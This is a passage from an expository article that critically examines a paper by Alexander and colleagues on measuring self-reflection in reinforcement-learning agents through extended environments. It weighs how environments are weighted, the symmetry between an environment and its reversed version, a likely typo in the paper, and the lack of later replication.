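π_RC would get a low score from a library full of environments that punish freezing. Alexander and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Besides calling such environments contrived, they conjecture that, on average, the environments where the check lowers reward are more contrived than the ones where it raises reward. A weighting in the spirit of Legg and Hutter, with more weight on simpler environments, would then favor the check. In the July 2022 version they add that they don't know of any natural-seeming environment where π_RC would generally do worse than π.

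However, a contrived environment isn't necessarily complicated. As with the test on t, reversing a rule that rewards freezing produces a rule that punishes it, and the program's length barely changes. A weighting based on program length would therefore give the two environments similar weights, even if one seems more natural to us.

This symmetry also weakens the objection. Suppose an environment and its opposite always have equal weight, as in the first experiment. If the rewards depend only on the copy's answers, and the test histories contain no rewards that would change sign, the check loses in one environment whatever it gains in the other. Environments that simply reward or punish freezing therefore cancel out, and the average depends on the environments where the agent's own actions matter. In those, a learner can often do well whichever sign the rewards have. Once the copy has frozen,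 the learner can repeat its first action if matching the copy is rewarded, and choose another action if it isn't. This is probably the best argument that the check would help on average, though the paper doesn't include it. It isn't a proof, because the copy may never freeze, as in the reversed version of Ignore Rewards, and some learners may do better with an unfrozen copy.

The average depends on how the environments are weighted. Alexander and colleagues divide extended environments into three types: π_RC does better than π in type 1, worse in type 2, and equally well in type 3. If type 1 dominates the heavily weighted environments, π_RC should have the higher Υ_ext, their measure of self-reflection. They then write that π_RC should have the lower score if "type (3)" dominates. This must be a slip for type 2, because type 3 environments can't favor either policy.

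The result depends on the reference machine, so the authors claim only that it "at least seems plausible" that π_RC would tend to score higher on a sufficiently natural machine, if π is intelligent and not already self-reflective. The first experiment also depends on a weighting, which gives equal weight to each of the 25 environments the authors chose and zero weight to every other environment except the opposites.

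### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated either experiment. Alexander and Pedersen cite the paper but don't test the reality check. They say they can't state their own conjecture about SelfRefl(A) as a theorem, partly because A might already reflect on its behavior in the required way, in which case SelfRefl(A) might do no better than A.

The conjecture about the reality check has the same difficulty because it covers only agents that are "not already self-reflective". If we use Υ_ext to identify those agents, we select ones that do badly in extended environments, and they have more room to improve whatever we do to them. A fair test would need to identify unreflective agents in some other way before measuring their rewards.
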